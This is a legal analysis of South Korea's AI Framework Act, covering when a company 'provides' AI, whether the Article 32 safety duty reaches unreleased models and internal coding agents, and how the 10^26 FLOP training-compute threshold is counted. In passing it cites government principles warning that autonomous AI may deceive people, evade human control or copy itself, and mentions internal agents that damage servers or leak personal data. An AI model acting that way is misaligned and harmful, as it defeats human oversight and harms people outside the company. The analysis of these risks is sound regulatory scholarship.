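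Whether submitting a model for evaluation counts as providing it can depend on the terms of the evaluation. If a program requires teams to publish their models, or lets businesses try them as part of the scoring, those steps count as providing even if the evaluation itself does not. An agency also goes beyond evaluation if it keeps a submitted model and uses it for its own administration. The ministry both runs the program and enforces the Act, so it could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence to the program's rules or to its guidelines.

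### Free release of model weights

A developer releases a model's weights when it lets others download the numerical values the model learned in training, so they can run the model on their own computers. Such a release does not fall outside the Act just because it is free, since "provide" does not mean "sell".

The structure of the definition also supports this reading. A company that builds a service on downloaded weights is an AI-using operator only if a development business operator provided the model. If publishing weights did not count as providing the model, the company would fall outside the Act merely by choosing a free one. The guideline on operator duties evidently treats such companies as covered, since it includes separate advice for operators that use open-source models, such as checking known vulnerabilities, testing inputs and outputs, and following security updates from the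 model's community.

Some duties still don't suit developers that publish weights. Park notes that the ministry, in its guidelines, expects developers of high-impact AI to inform and train the companies that use it, which is hard when anyone can download the model from a public website. The presidential AI council has asked the ministry to adjust the obligations for open-weight models where the company deploying them can be identified. Park and the council both assume that a developer can be an operator by releasing a model for free.

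The hobby exception from the January briefing may protect an individual who uploads a small model once. It would be a weaker defense for a company, since a free release often serves to promote its paid products. The ministry's remarks do not make clear whether a university laboratory's regular research releases would count as continuous use for business. If someone steals a model's weights and publishes them, the developer has not provided the model, even though outsiders now have it.

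### Products made with an unreleased model

Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger model's answers, a process called distillation. They may release only the smaller model.

Under the text, the company provides the smaller model. The larger model was a tool for developing it, which matches the ministry's exclusion for AI that a company uses internally to develop its products. The guideline on operator duties defines the AI lifecycle as development, deployment, operation and disposal. A regulator could therefore ask what faults the smaller model inherited in training, but customers still would not have received the larger model.

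A company also provides its larger model if customers reach it indirectly. For example, some products answer easy questions with a small model and pass harder ones to a large one. The company then provides both, even if it has never announced the large one. A compressed copy of the large model is harder to classify. If it behaves almost exactly like the original, a court could find that releasing the copy amounts to releasing the original. Neither the Act nor the ministry's known guidance contains a test for when two versions of a company's own model are the same AI.

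Software written by an unreleased agent is easier to classify. Customers who buy an accounting program receive the program, not the agent that wrote it, so the company provides only a result of using AI. Shin & Kim applies the same reasoning to creative work, treating someone who merely uses AI output in their own content as a user, not an operator. If the program contains its own AI model, the company provides that model but still not the agent.

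Results are harder to separate from services when customers order them one at a time. A law firm might use an internal agent to draft contracts, which its lawyers then check and send to clients. If the firm instead let clients send instructions to the agent and returned its drafts automatically, the arrangement would come close to the guideline on operator duties' definition of an AI service, which covers services that let people use AI for functions such as analysis, prediction or creation. The boundary probably depends on whether the customer or the company directs the AI, but the ministry has not set out such a test. According to Park, the presidential council has asked the ministry to clarify how closely an output must be connected to an operator's AI product or service before the transparency duties apply.

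## Which duties depend on release and which do not

A company must provide some AI to be an AI business operator. Most of the duties in Articles 31 to 36 also apply only to the AI, products or services that the operator provides. The safety duty in Article 32 has no such condition. This difference could determine whether a company that sells one model and keeps a stronger one in-house has any duties for the stronger model.

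### What sets off each duty

The table shows how the ministry divides these duties between the two types of operator, according to Park. The triggers follow the English translation that Park reproduces from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, except for Article 36, which Park summarizes.

| Article | Duty | Who owes it, according to the ministry | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI | AI-using operators | The operator "intends to provide" a product or service using such AI |
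| 31(2) | Mark the output of generative AI | AI-using operators | The operator provides generative AI, or a product or service using it |
| 31(3) | Mark realistic artificial sound, images and video | AI-using operators | The operator provides such output |
| 32 | Manage risks and safety accidents | Development operators | The system's training compute reaches the decree's threshold |
| 33 | Check whether AI is high-impact | Development operators | The operator provides AI, or a product or service using it |
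| 34 | Take measures such as risk management and human oversight | Both | The operator provides high-impact AI, or a product or service using it |
| 35 | Make an effort to assess the impact on people's rights | AI-using operators | The operator provides a product or service using high-impact AI |
| 36 | Appoint a local representative | Foreign operators of both types | Revenue, number of Korean users or an earlier fine |

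Articles 31(1), 33 and 35 require an operator to notify users, review the AI or assess its impact "in advance", that is, before release. These duties still depend on release, because a company that skips the high-impact review and then cancels the launch has not provided any AI without a review.

Article 31(3) is a partial exception, because it applies when an operator provides output, whether or not anyone outside the company can use the model that made it. Suppose a company that sells a chatbot also has an unreleased video model, and uses that model to make a realistic advertisement, which it posts. Read literally, Article 31(3) requires the company to mark the advertisement. The ministry would probably disagree, since under its guideline a company that provides only the results of using AI is not an AI-using operator. Even if the duty applied, it would concern the advertisement and would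 not require the company to make the model safer.

Article 36 does not depend on the release of any particular model either. But it applies only to companies that are already operators, and it requires them to appoint a representative, not to do anything about a model.

### How the safety duty could start before release

Suppose a Korean company already sells a chatbot. In March it finishes training a much larger model, which passes the compute threshold. In April its engineers start using the model as a coding agent, and in October the company releases it to customers. The transparency and high-impact duties do not affect the model until the company prepares for the October launch, but the safety duty might apply from the spring.

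The argument for this is that the company is an AI business operator because it provides the chatbot, and Article 32(1) requires an AI business operator to ensure the safety of any AI system whose cumulative training compute reaches the threshold. The article does not limit this duty to systems the operator provides. The new model reaches the threshold during training, so nothing in the article postpones the duty until October.

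The wording of the neighboring articles supports this reading. Six paragraphs in Articles 31, 33, 34 and 35 make a duty conditional on providing something, so the drafters evidently knew how to write that condition. Article 32 has no such condition, and translation does not seem to explain the omission. The Business Software Alliance's Korean summary of Article 32, in comments to the ministry dated 24 August 2026, also lacks the word 제공 (*jegong*, "provision"). Article 32 is also an obligation, rather than a softer kind of rule that might need less precise wording. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's bilingual contents list, the headings of Articles 31 and 32 both contain 의무 (*uimu*), meaning an obligation, while the heading of Article 34 contains 책무 (*chaengmu*), which the institute translates as "responsibilities".

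The article also requires the operator to identify, assess and reduce risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle", which on any ordinary reading includes training. The alliance reads Article 32 this way too, and complains that it holds companies that adapt a model responsible for development and training stages in which they took no part. If the duty started only in October, the company in the example could review the risks of training afterwards, but it would be too late to manage them as they arose.

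The purpose of the safety duty is a further reason to apply it before a model has users. Telling users that a product contains AI makes no sense without users, but the ministry's safety guideline, according to Park, is designed to protect public welfare against the specific risks of the most advanced systems. An agent that damages another company's servers, or a model copied by thieves, can harm people who never used it.

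### How far the objections go

#### Operator status may cover only the AI a company provides

If operator status exists separately for each model, the argument fails because Article 32 binds only operators. The company would be an operator for its chatbot but would not become one for the new model until October. This reading is the more likely of the two, for the reasons given earlier.

Article 31(1) applies to an operator that "intends to provide" a product, so a company must be able to be an operator before it has provided that product. No company could meet this description on a strict per-model reading, under which a company is an operator only for models it has already provided. The wording fits better if an operator is a company already in the business of providing AI.

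A court could reply that the drafters meant anyone about to launch a product, whether or not they were an operator yet. That interpretation is plausible in an Act with so many drafting faults, and it avoids the strange result that an established company would have to notify users in advance but a newcomer would not. Article 31(1) therefore weakens the per-model reading only slightly.

#### Article 32 may assume that the operator provides the system

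Even if operator status covers the whole company, a court could find that Article 32 applies on the assumption that a model is provided to others, as the Shin & Kim client note appears to assume.

Better support comes from how the ministry applies Article 34. That article applies only when an operator provides high-impact AI, but according to Park's summary, the ministry's guideline on it includes development tasks such as managing data, designing the algorithm and testing the system. So a duty can cover development work and still not arise until release. The phrase "throughout the entire AI lifecycle" may likewise describe which risks an operator must examine rather than when it must start.

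Article 32's mention of the lifecycle cannot always require action during training. A company that has never provided any AI is not an operator while it trains its first model, and when it releases that model, it can only examine the training stage in retrospect. If Article 32 allows this for newcomers, the mention of the lifecycle does not prove that established companies must start before release.

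This objection largely answers the argument from the lifecycle, but it does not explain why Article 32 lacks the condition that the drafters put into six nearby paragraphs. A court would have to add the condition itself. Korean courts interpret burdensome rules strictly, so they might be more willing to add words that narrow a duty than words that widen it. But a strict interpretation normally starts from the text, and the text of Article 32 covers the new model as soon as its training compute passes the threshold.

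#### The decree's other conditions

The decree adds two conditions to the compute threshold. The system must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and its risks must be capable of broadly and seriously affecting life, physical safety or basic rights.

The first of these conditions, as the Business Software Alliance quotes it, requires the system to be 구축·운영 (*guchuk, unyeong*), "built and operated", with such technology. A model that nobody runs after training has been built but is hardly being operated. In the example, the duty would therefore start in April instead of March. The condition would also exclude experimental models that a company trains, tests once and abandons, although a long series of internal tests might count as operation.

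The same words are of little help to the owner of an internal agent, because a company that uses a coding agent every day is operating it, even if no customer ever sees it. The decree uses a verb that also fits internal use, rather than "provided." This makes it harder to find a release requirement in the decree, though it doesn't show that the decree was written with internal agents in mind.

The condition about effects on people excludes more systems. A company could argue that a system without outside users cannot have a broad effect on anyone's safety. This argument is convincing for a model that runs on isolated machines and only answers researchers' questions about mathematics, but less so for an agent that can reach outside networks. The condition concerns what a system could do, so the company cannot rely on having had no accidents so far.

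The government recognizes some risks that do not depend on an AI having customers. Its AI Ethics Principles of August 2026 list, among the possible dangers of more autonomous AI, that it may deceive people, evade human control, or copy and spread itself against people's intentions, all of which an agent used only internally could do.

#### A model may not be a system

Article 32 applies to an "AI system", and a newly trained model may not be one yet. The Business Software Alliance distinguishes between a model, the underlying technology, and a system, which combines one or more models with other components for a particular use. It told the ministry that neither the Act nor the draft notice makes clear which the safety duty covers.

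Under the alliance's distinction, the company has only a model in March. It has a system by April, because the engineers have connected the model to the company's code and tools. The objection could therefore delay the duty by some weeks, but it would not exempt the agent. It might not even delay the duty, because the Act defines an AI system very broadly. ITIF has urged the National Assembly to narrow the definition to systems that create new governance problems, but a model above the compute threshold might well meet the narrower definition too.

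The alliance asked the ministry to apply the duty to models rather than systems, mainly because the threshold measures the computation used to train a model. If the ministry agreed, software companies that build applications on other firms' models would more easily fall outside the duty. But a finished model would then be enough to trigger the duty, so developers of unreleased models could lose the argument that it doesn't apply until they build something with the model.

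#### The result for the company in the example

The table shows how these points apply to the three stages. The middle column is based on the assumptions that status covers the whole company and that a court does not add a release condition to Article 32.

| Stage | Safety duty if operator status covers the company | Safety duty if status covers only the AI provided |
|---|---|---|
| March: training ends | Doubtful, since nobody operates the model and it may not be a system | None |
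| April: engineers use it as an agent | Applies if the agent could have a broad and serious effect on people | None |
| October: customers receive it | Applies if the decree's conditions are met | Applies if the decree's conditions are met, and includes risks from training |

The safety duty is thus most likely to apply before release when a company already provides some AI and runs a very large model as an internal agent. Even then, the duty probably does not apply, because either the per-model reading or the implied release condition would be enough to exclude the company. But the text is open enough that such a company cannot treat the question as settled.

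### What the ministry has indicated about development

Neither the ministry nor the AI Safety Institute is known to have stated whether the safety duty can start before release. The ministry's draft notice on how to carry out the duty comes closest. According to the Business Software Alliance, the draft places the duty on two groups:

- developers of covered systems,
- operators that change an AI system so substantially that it becomes a covered system.

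In the alliance's account, neither description mentions release. An operator that substantially changes a system comes under the duty by making that change. A company that trains an existing model further until it passes the threshold, then keeps the result for its own staff, would meet the description of such an operator on the day the extra training ended.

The draft's definitions have no release requirement either. The alliance quotes a definition of "risk" that covers the likelihood and severity of harm to life, physical safety or basic rights across the AI lifecycle. A "safety accident" occurs when an AI failure or similar event makes such a risk real or seriously harms public safety. An agent used only inside the company could cause such an accident.

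These passages suggest that the ministry's officials associate the duty more with developing a model than with selling it, but they are not a decision about unreleased models. The alliance objected that a company that fine-tunes a model would have to document training decisions it did not make and could not check. Its members could have that problem only with models that another developer had already provided to them, so the complaint was not about unreleased models.

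The notice also cannot make a pure research laboratory liable, even if its final text refers simply to "developers". Article 32(3) lets the minister determine how operators carry out the duty and submit their results, but not extend the duty to companies that are not operators. "Developer" in the notice would therefore have to mean a developer that provides AI.

The minister has some power over timing. Article 32(2) requires operators to submit their results but sets no date, and Article 32(3) leaves the details of submission to the minister's notice. A deadline counted from the end of training would show that the ministry expects companies to start complying with Article 32(1) before release, while one counted from launch would suggest that it does not. Neither deadline would bind a court on the meaning of Article 32(1), but companies would know when the ministry expected their results.

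The alliance asked the ministry to put the notice on hold until a study group on improving the Act finished its work. The ministry formally launched that group in March 2026, and the alliance takes part in it. The alliance expects the group to examine whether training compute is still the right test, whether the duty should apply to models or systems, and who should owe it. The alliance does not mention release as a separate issue, but to decide who should owe the duty, the group would almost certainly have to consider companies that use their own models in-house.

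### An in-house hiring tool

Whether the high-impact duties depend on release is much less debatable. Suppose a retailer builds an AI system that scores job applications and rejects the weakest without a human decision, and uses it only for its own recruitment.

The tool may well be high-impact AI. In CSET's translation, the Act's definition includes systems used for judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as employment decisions. The definition depends on how a system is used, whether or not anyone sells it. According to Park, the ministry's guideline limits the hiring category to fully automated hiring, but this tool could still qualify because it rejects people automatically.

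Yet on the ministry's reading, the retailer owes none of the high-impact duties. Articles 33, 34 and 35 apply "when providing" AI or products and services that use it, and the retailer has not provided the tool to anyone. In Park's example, the developer is the supplier and the hiring company is the user. Here the retailer is both, so there is no separate user to protect. The rejected applicants are affected persons, but they have not received an AI product or service.

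The result would be the same if the retailer also sold a shopping assistant, which would make it an operator. Even if operator status covered the whole company, Articles 33 to 35 would apply only to the assistant, because that is the only AI the company provides.

The retailer's duties change if it licenses the tool to another company. Before doing so, it must check whether the tool is high-impact AI. If it is, the retailer needs the measures in Article 34, which include a plan for explaining the tool's results, with an overview of the training data, and documents showing what it did to make the tool safe and trustworthy. Under the ministry's guideline, a developer should also have dealt with data, design and testing at the development stage. The retailer could therefore need records from a period when the Act did not require it to keep any. If it thinks it might sell the tool one day, it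 would be wise to keep them from the start.

### Provisions that cover research without binding it

Some provisions of the Act apply to research and development whether or not a model is released, but they rely on encouragement and support. They come just before the binding duties, in the same chapter on ethics and trustworthiness.

#### The ethics principles of August 2026

Article 27 provides for national AI ethics principles. Government ministries jointly issued the current version, the AI Ethics Principles (대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙), on 21 August 2026. It sets out three values (human dignity, the common good of society, and sustainability) and seven principles: human-centeredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability, and transparency. The document states that it is a voluntary norm without legal force and does not replace legislation.

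The principles cover many more organizations than the Act's duties do. They define an "AI supplier" as a person or organization involved in planning, data processing, development, provision, operation or management across the AI lifecycle. The lifecycle begins with planning and includes model development and testing, and its stages need not occur in order. A laboratory that has never released a model is therefore an AI supplier, although it is not an AI business operator under the Act. The introduction to the principles also addresses researchers directly, alongside companies that develop and provide AI.

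An annex explains what suppliers should do under each principle. Several of its recommendations suit unreleased models and internal agents:

- identify risks during design and development, and try to reduce them,
- check from the development stage whether misuse could cause large-scale harm to society,
- set limits on what an AI system can access and do, and respond if it exceeds them,
- give people a way to check, restrict or stop the system where necessary.

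A developer that ignored all of this would not break the Act. The annex states that it should not be read as creating new duties or extending the principles. The ministry would therefore have trouble using the document's definition of the lifecycle to prove that Article 32 binds a developer before release. Still, the definition includes training, which is some evidence of how the government understands "lifecycle".

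The government plans to add a self-assessment checklist with more specific points and to review the principles regularly. Ministries can also use the principles as a basis for standards in their own fields. These standards would need their own basis in legislation to bind a laboratory.

#### Ethics committees and verification

Under Article 28, research and educational institutions whose staff develop AI may set up "private autonomous" ethics committees (the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation), and so may AI business operators. The committees are optional, though CSET describes the Act as encouraging them. The Act mentions these institutions separately from operators, which suggests that its drafters knew an organization could develop AI without being an operator. Article 32 does not mention such organizations.

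A committee could be useful for the models that the binding duties may not cover, because it could review a training plan or an internal agent's permissions long before anyone considered a release. But it would be part of the company, which would decide how much to show it.

Article 30 covers support for verifying and certifying that AI is safe and trustworthy. Park reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents technology companies, asked the government in 2025 not to make outside certification or verification mandatory. Article 30(3) asks operators to try to get verification or certification before they provide high-impact AI. This does not apply to a developer that intends to keep its model in-house, though the developer can still ask an outside body to test the model.

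## The 10^26 training-compute threshold and Korean models

Even if the safety duty can start before release, it applies to an unreleased model only if the model is, or is part of, a covered system. Article 24 of the enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOPs of cumulative training compute. The decree covers a system only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

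The duty therefore excludes both a dangerous model trained with 10^25 FLOPs and a harmless one trained with 10^27. The final decree provides no alternative to meeting the compute threshold, although some early summaries suggest one. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, an account of the September 2025 drafts by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the duty as covering systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk".

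The Ministry of Science and ICT said in November 2025 that it had considered the US standard and technical progress when choosing the 10^26 threshold. The US standard came from a 2023 executive order, which the US government revoked in January 2025, a year before the Korean decree took effect. California's law on frontier AI, in force since 1 January 2026, still uses the same figure. Park points out that California's law covers only general-purpose models, while the Korean decree covers AI systems of any kind. A very large model for driving cars or designing proteins could therefore also fall under the Korean decree.

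### The conditions without a number

Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the 2025 draft covered systems that reached 10^26 FLOPs and also met criteria the minister would announce, taking into account the state of the technology and the degree of risk. The final decree states the conditions on technology and risk itself instead of leaving them to the minister, but gives no measurable test for either.

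The developer must first judge for itself whether Article 32 applies to its model. Under Article 33, a company can ask the ministry to confirm whether its AI is high-impact, but Article 32 has no such procedure. The ministry's January 2026 safety guideline covers how to determine which systems and companies fall under the duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*, though only as a reference. The ministry can reject the developer's judgment and order it to comply, and a court would make the final decision. If the model is unreleased, the ministry may not know that there is a judgment to check.

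The decree also may not have the authority to add these conditions. Article 32(1) lets it set a standard for cumulative training compute but does not mention technology or risk. Developers have no reason to complain, because the extra conditions only narrow the duty. Someone harmed by a system above the 10^26 threshold might argue that the decree cut back a duty the National Assembly had imposed without those conditions. The ministry is unlikely to argue this against its own decree.

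The technology condition will probably exclude few systems that pass the compute test, because few companies would use that much computation on outdated methods. A Korean developer that reached 10^26 in 2027 could argue that its model was no longer state of the art because foreign companies had reached that level years earlier, but the condition concerns the technology used, not the model's rank.

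An agent with access to outside networks can meet the risk condition without being released, and a change in the ministry's drafts has made this easier to argue. The September 2025 draft notice on safety defined "risk" as the possibility that the use of an AI system might infringe basic rights or endanger public safety, according to *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a client note from the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL). Under that definition, a developer could have argued that its unreleased model was not yet in use, although its own engineers might have been using it. The definition in the August 2026 draft covers the whole AI lifecycle, not only use.

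"Basic rights" is also a broad term. The Business Software Alliance notes that the Korean constitution protects privacy, property, equality and free expression, among many other rights. An internal agent that leaked the personal data of millions of people could affect basic rights without injuring anyone. The effect would still have to be broad and serious, which rules out most ordinary malfunctions.

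### How to estimate training compute

The threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed. The Japanese technology company NEC, in slides on the EU's rules, compares FLOP to a car's odometer (*EU AI法 GPAIガイドラインについて* (2025)). FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed. The two are easy to confuse. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, for example, gave the US threshold as 10^26 operations per second, although it was also a total.

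For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case the formula includes only the active ones.

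A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 6 × 10^11 operations per training token, so it reaches 10^26 operations after about 170 trillion tokens.

Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision often used for training. In practice it achieves perhaps 40% of that rate, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and would reach 10^26 in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. With 1,000 chips, it would take almost eight years.

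According to Baker Botts, the ministry's 2025 draft guideline offered developers three methods: a theoretical estimate like the one above, an empirical or statistical estimate, and hardware logs. These can give different results. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later, which can raise the actual number of operations per parameter and token from six to about eight. A model at 8 × 10^25 by the formula could then come to almost 1.1 × 10^26 in the logs. Unless the ministry decides which method takes precedence, a developer near the threshold can choose the one that keeps its model below it.

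### Where Korean models stand

The largest Korean models with published training figures are far below the threshold. The table applies the formula to numbers from the developers' technical reports, published between July 2025 and early 2026.

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | LG AI Research | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.7% |
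| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.0% |
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.5% |
| Solar Open | Upstage | 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4% |

A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters in total but uses only 33 billion for each token, so it took less computation to train than the much smaller EXAONE 4.0. The parameter count in a press release is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is near the threshold.

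These figures fit Park's statement in spring 2026 that no Korean model had reached 10^26. For comparison, Park cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, but calls such projections speculative.

Park's statement probably still holds in December 2026, though with less certainty. To reach 10^26, a Korean developer would have had to use almost forty times the training compute of EXAONE 4.0. Even a model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, well beyond anything in the table, would come to only 1.2 × 10^25. But the table leaves out later models and most reinforcement learning, and companies don't have to publish figures for models they don't release.

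#### Planned computing clusters

Korea's plans for new data centers could change this within a few years. The national AI action plan for 2026–2028 includes computing infrastructure and Korean models among its twelve strategic areas. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the government intends to spend more than 6 trillion won (about 4 billion US dollars) on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, and less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust.

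In October 2025 Nvidia announced that Korea would receive more than 260,000 of its chips, with about 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai and about 60,000 for the internet company Naver. At the H100's rate, 50,000 chips training a single model would reach 10^26 in 58 days, and newer chips would take less than half as long. The government also plans a National AI Computing Center in Haenam with at least 15,000 chips by 2028, which would reach 10^26 in a little over six months at the H100's rate.

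A medium-sized data center could also reach the threshold. According to *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026), in November 2026 the government set out an exemption from the power-grid impact assessment for AI data centers of up to 50 megawatts outside the capital region. If each chip takes about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a 50-megawatt site can run 25,000 chips. At the H100's rate, they would reach 10^26 operations in about four months.

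A Korean model may still not cross the threshold soon. Many companies will share the government's chips, and manufacturers want theirs for factories, robots and cars as well as for language models. The most likely candidates are companies with a large cluster of their own and a reason to build a general model, such as Naver or SK. These companies also have many internal uses for an unreleased model.

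### What the draft notice counts

The Business Software Alliance quotes part of the rule for counting training compute in the ministry's draft notice of August 2026. The rule, Article 3(2), counts all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular tasks). A developer may leave out computation that did not materially contribute to an actual improvement in the AI's performance. The alliance objects that the draft does not define a material contribution.

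#### Abandoned runs

Suppose a developer's final training run takes 8 × 10^25 FLOPs, after two failed attempts of 1.5 × 10^25 each. Counting the failed attempts raises the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold.

The developer has a good case for leaving failed runs out of the compute total, because it discarded the models they produced and that computation did not train the system it now has. The ministry could reply that engineers learn from failures and that the final model is better for it. But by that reasoning almost every experiment in the company's history would count, and the exclusion would cover very little.

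If a training run stops and resumes from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy contributed to the final model and should count. Only the work between the saved copy and the stop, which the engineers discarded, is a candidate for exclusion.

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to good results. California's law expressly includes this computation. The passages of the Korean draft that the alliance quotes do not mention it, but "all" training-related computation almost certainly includes it. Unsuccessful attempts should count too, since the model also learns from them.

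A developer that applies the formula only to its original training text will therefore report too little compute. For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs. If the model then generates 50 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on all of them, each token takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on. This adds 4 × 10^25 FLOPs and brings the total to 5.2 × 10^25, more than four times the original figure.

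#### Data from an unreleased model

It is much less clear whether the draft counts the computation a large in-house model uses to write training data for a smaller one. "Preprocessing" normally means cleaning and sorting existing data. But the draft counts all training-related computation, and producing text only to train a model is related to training. The EU's AI Act is clearer because one of its recitals lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

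Generating training data with a model can take a lot of compute. A model with 500 billion active parameters uses about 10^25 FLOPs to generate 10 trillion tokens. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on those tokens takes only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOPs. The smaller model's total is then about 12% of the threshold if the compute used to generate the data counts, and about 2% if it doesn't.

The computation that trained the larger model surely helped the smaller model perform better, so the draft's exclusion would not cover it. But Article 32 refers to the cumulative training compute of an AI system, which most readers would take to mean the system's own training. If the larger model's training also counted, any small model that learned from a model above 10^26 would be above 10^26 itself.

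On the narrower and more natural reading, a company could train a model above the threshold, use it only to produce training data for a small model that stays far below the threshold, and sell the small model. The small model would not be covered. The large model would meet the compute condition, but the safety duty probably does not apply to it without a release. The company could then owe no safety duty for either model, even though the product's abilities come largely from the large one.

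#### Systems with several models

The decree applies the compute threshold to AI systems, and a system can contain more than one model. If an internal agent combines two models trained separately with 6 × 10^25 FLOPs each, their total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The word "cumulative" could allow the two figures to be added, though it more naturally refers to successive stages of training. Under the alliance's proposal to apply the duty to models instead of systems, each model would be counted separately and fall below the threshold.

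### When a modification crosses the line

Under Article 3(1) of the draft notice, an operator whose substantial change turns a system into a covered one takes on the whole safety duty. Suppose company A supplies a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOPs, and company B uses another 6 × 10^24 FLOPs to train it further. The total is 1.01 × 10^26 FLOPs, of which B contributed about 6%. If the change is substantial and the other conditions hold, B has the full duty and A has none, because A's own model is below the threshold.

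The Business Software Alliance objects to this rule because companies like B usually cannot see A's training data, model architecture or test results. It also complains that the draft does not define a substantial change, although companies routinely fine-tune models and need to know when the duty applies. The alliance wants B to be responsible only for the risks that B's own changes create, and it does not want A to be automatically responsible for those risks.

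The objection is convincing about B's knowledge, but the proposed remedy leaves a gap. If B answers only for its own changes and A has no duty, nobody has to examine the risks from the first 94% of the training. Requiring A to give B the necessary information would address this better than just reducing B's duty.

The EU chose a test based on the size of the modification. According to NEC, the European Commission asked in a 2025 consultation whether a company that modifies a model should count as its provider above figures such as 3 × 10^21 or 3 × 10^24 FLOPs. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission set the threshold at a third of the compute used for the original model. B would have to use about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOPs to reach that, so it would not qualify.

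The Korean rule also has an odd gap. If A's model had already taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs to train and met the other conditions, it would have been a covered system before B modified it. The modification rule, as the alliance describes it, would not apply, because B's changes would not have made the model a covered system. A company that slightly changes a model just below the threshold could therefore have more obligations than one that substantially changes a much larger model.

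Korean companies may pass 10^26 most quickly by starting from someone else's model, since the earlier training already counts. A company that downloads a foreign model and trains it further for its own engineers should find out how much computation went into the original. Many developers do not publish that figure, so the company may have to estimate it from the number of parameters and training tokens. But the modification rule does not apply if the company provides no AI to anyone.

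### Computation that the threshold misses

Critics object to the threshold for opposite reasons. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports complaints that the government's 2025 draft defined the AI under the safety duty far too narrowly. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* also expected the rules to cover only a very limited set of advanced models. ITIF argues that duties based on compute thresholds add paperwork without making companies more accountable. Both complaints can be right, because a threshold can miss most risky systems and still burden the few companies above it.

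Park criticizes the threshold for measuring training computation. Park argues that, as agents and reasoning models develop, the computation a model uses when it runs has become just as vital to its abilities. A reasoning model can use this computation to try several approaches to a problem and check its answers. Park cites research by Charlie Snell and colleagues, who found that on some problems a smaller model with extra computation at run time could outperform a model 14 times its size.

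This weakness matters a great deal for internal agents. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If a company runs 10,000 copies as agents, and each writes 10 million tokens a day, they use about 7 × 10^24 operations in a year. None of this counts toward the decree's threshold unless the company uses the agents' work to train a model.

However, run-time computation would be hard to use as a replacement. Training compute is fixed once training ends, and a developer can calculate it from a few numbers. Run-time computation changes from day to day with the number of agents and the difficulty of their tasks, so the safety duty could apply to a system and then stop applying within a week. For an agent that works only inside a company, the ministry would also depend entirely on that company's records to measure it.

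## What the safety duty requires and how it is enforced

In the earlier example, a Korean company sells a chatbot and its engineers use a much larger, unreleased model as a coding agent. If the agent is a covered system and the safety duty applies before release, Article 32 requires the company to identify, assess and reduce the agent's risks, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents, and submit the results to the minister.

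The Act covers all this in a few lines, and the ministry's AI Safety Assurance Guideline of January 2026 adds practical advice. The ministry prepared it with ETRI, the state-funded research institute that houses the AI Safety Institute. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guideline deals with finding and reducing foreseeable risks, continuous monitoring, reporting incidents inside and outside the company, and submitting results.

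### Managing the agent's risks

The company must first identify what could go wrong. The lawyer Jaesik Moon, in *The Basic AI Act*, gives functional errors, data bias and misuse as examples of the risks behind Article 32. A coding agent might delete a database by mistake, or an employee might use it to break into a competitor's network. Data bias matters less for an agent that writes code than for one that ranks job applicants.

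The guideline limits this work to risks that a developer can reasonably foresee. An earlier draft of the ministry's safety notice, from September 2025, had a similar limit, which BKL summarized as "technically foreseeable cases." A developer can learn about a released product's risks from customers' complaints and outside researchers, but for an unreleased model it has little except its own tests, so a company that tests less will foresee less. It would be odd if testing less reduced the company's duty, and the ministry could reasonably argue that a competent developer would have run the tests.

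Assessing a risk means estimating how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. To reduce the risk, the company might run the agent on isolated machines, restrict the accounts it can use, or require an engineer to approve certain actions. Because the duty covers the whole lifecycle, the company also has to consider risks that remain after it stops using the model, such as theft of weights left on a server.

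Article 32 sets no maximum level of risk, and the company does not need the minister's permission to run the agent. It could submit an assessment that shows a serious remaining risk and keep using the agent. The ministry would then have to argue that the company had not reduced the risk enough, but the Act sets no standard for how much is enough.

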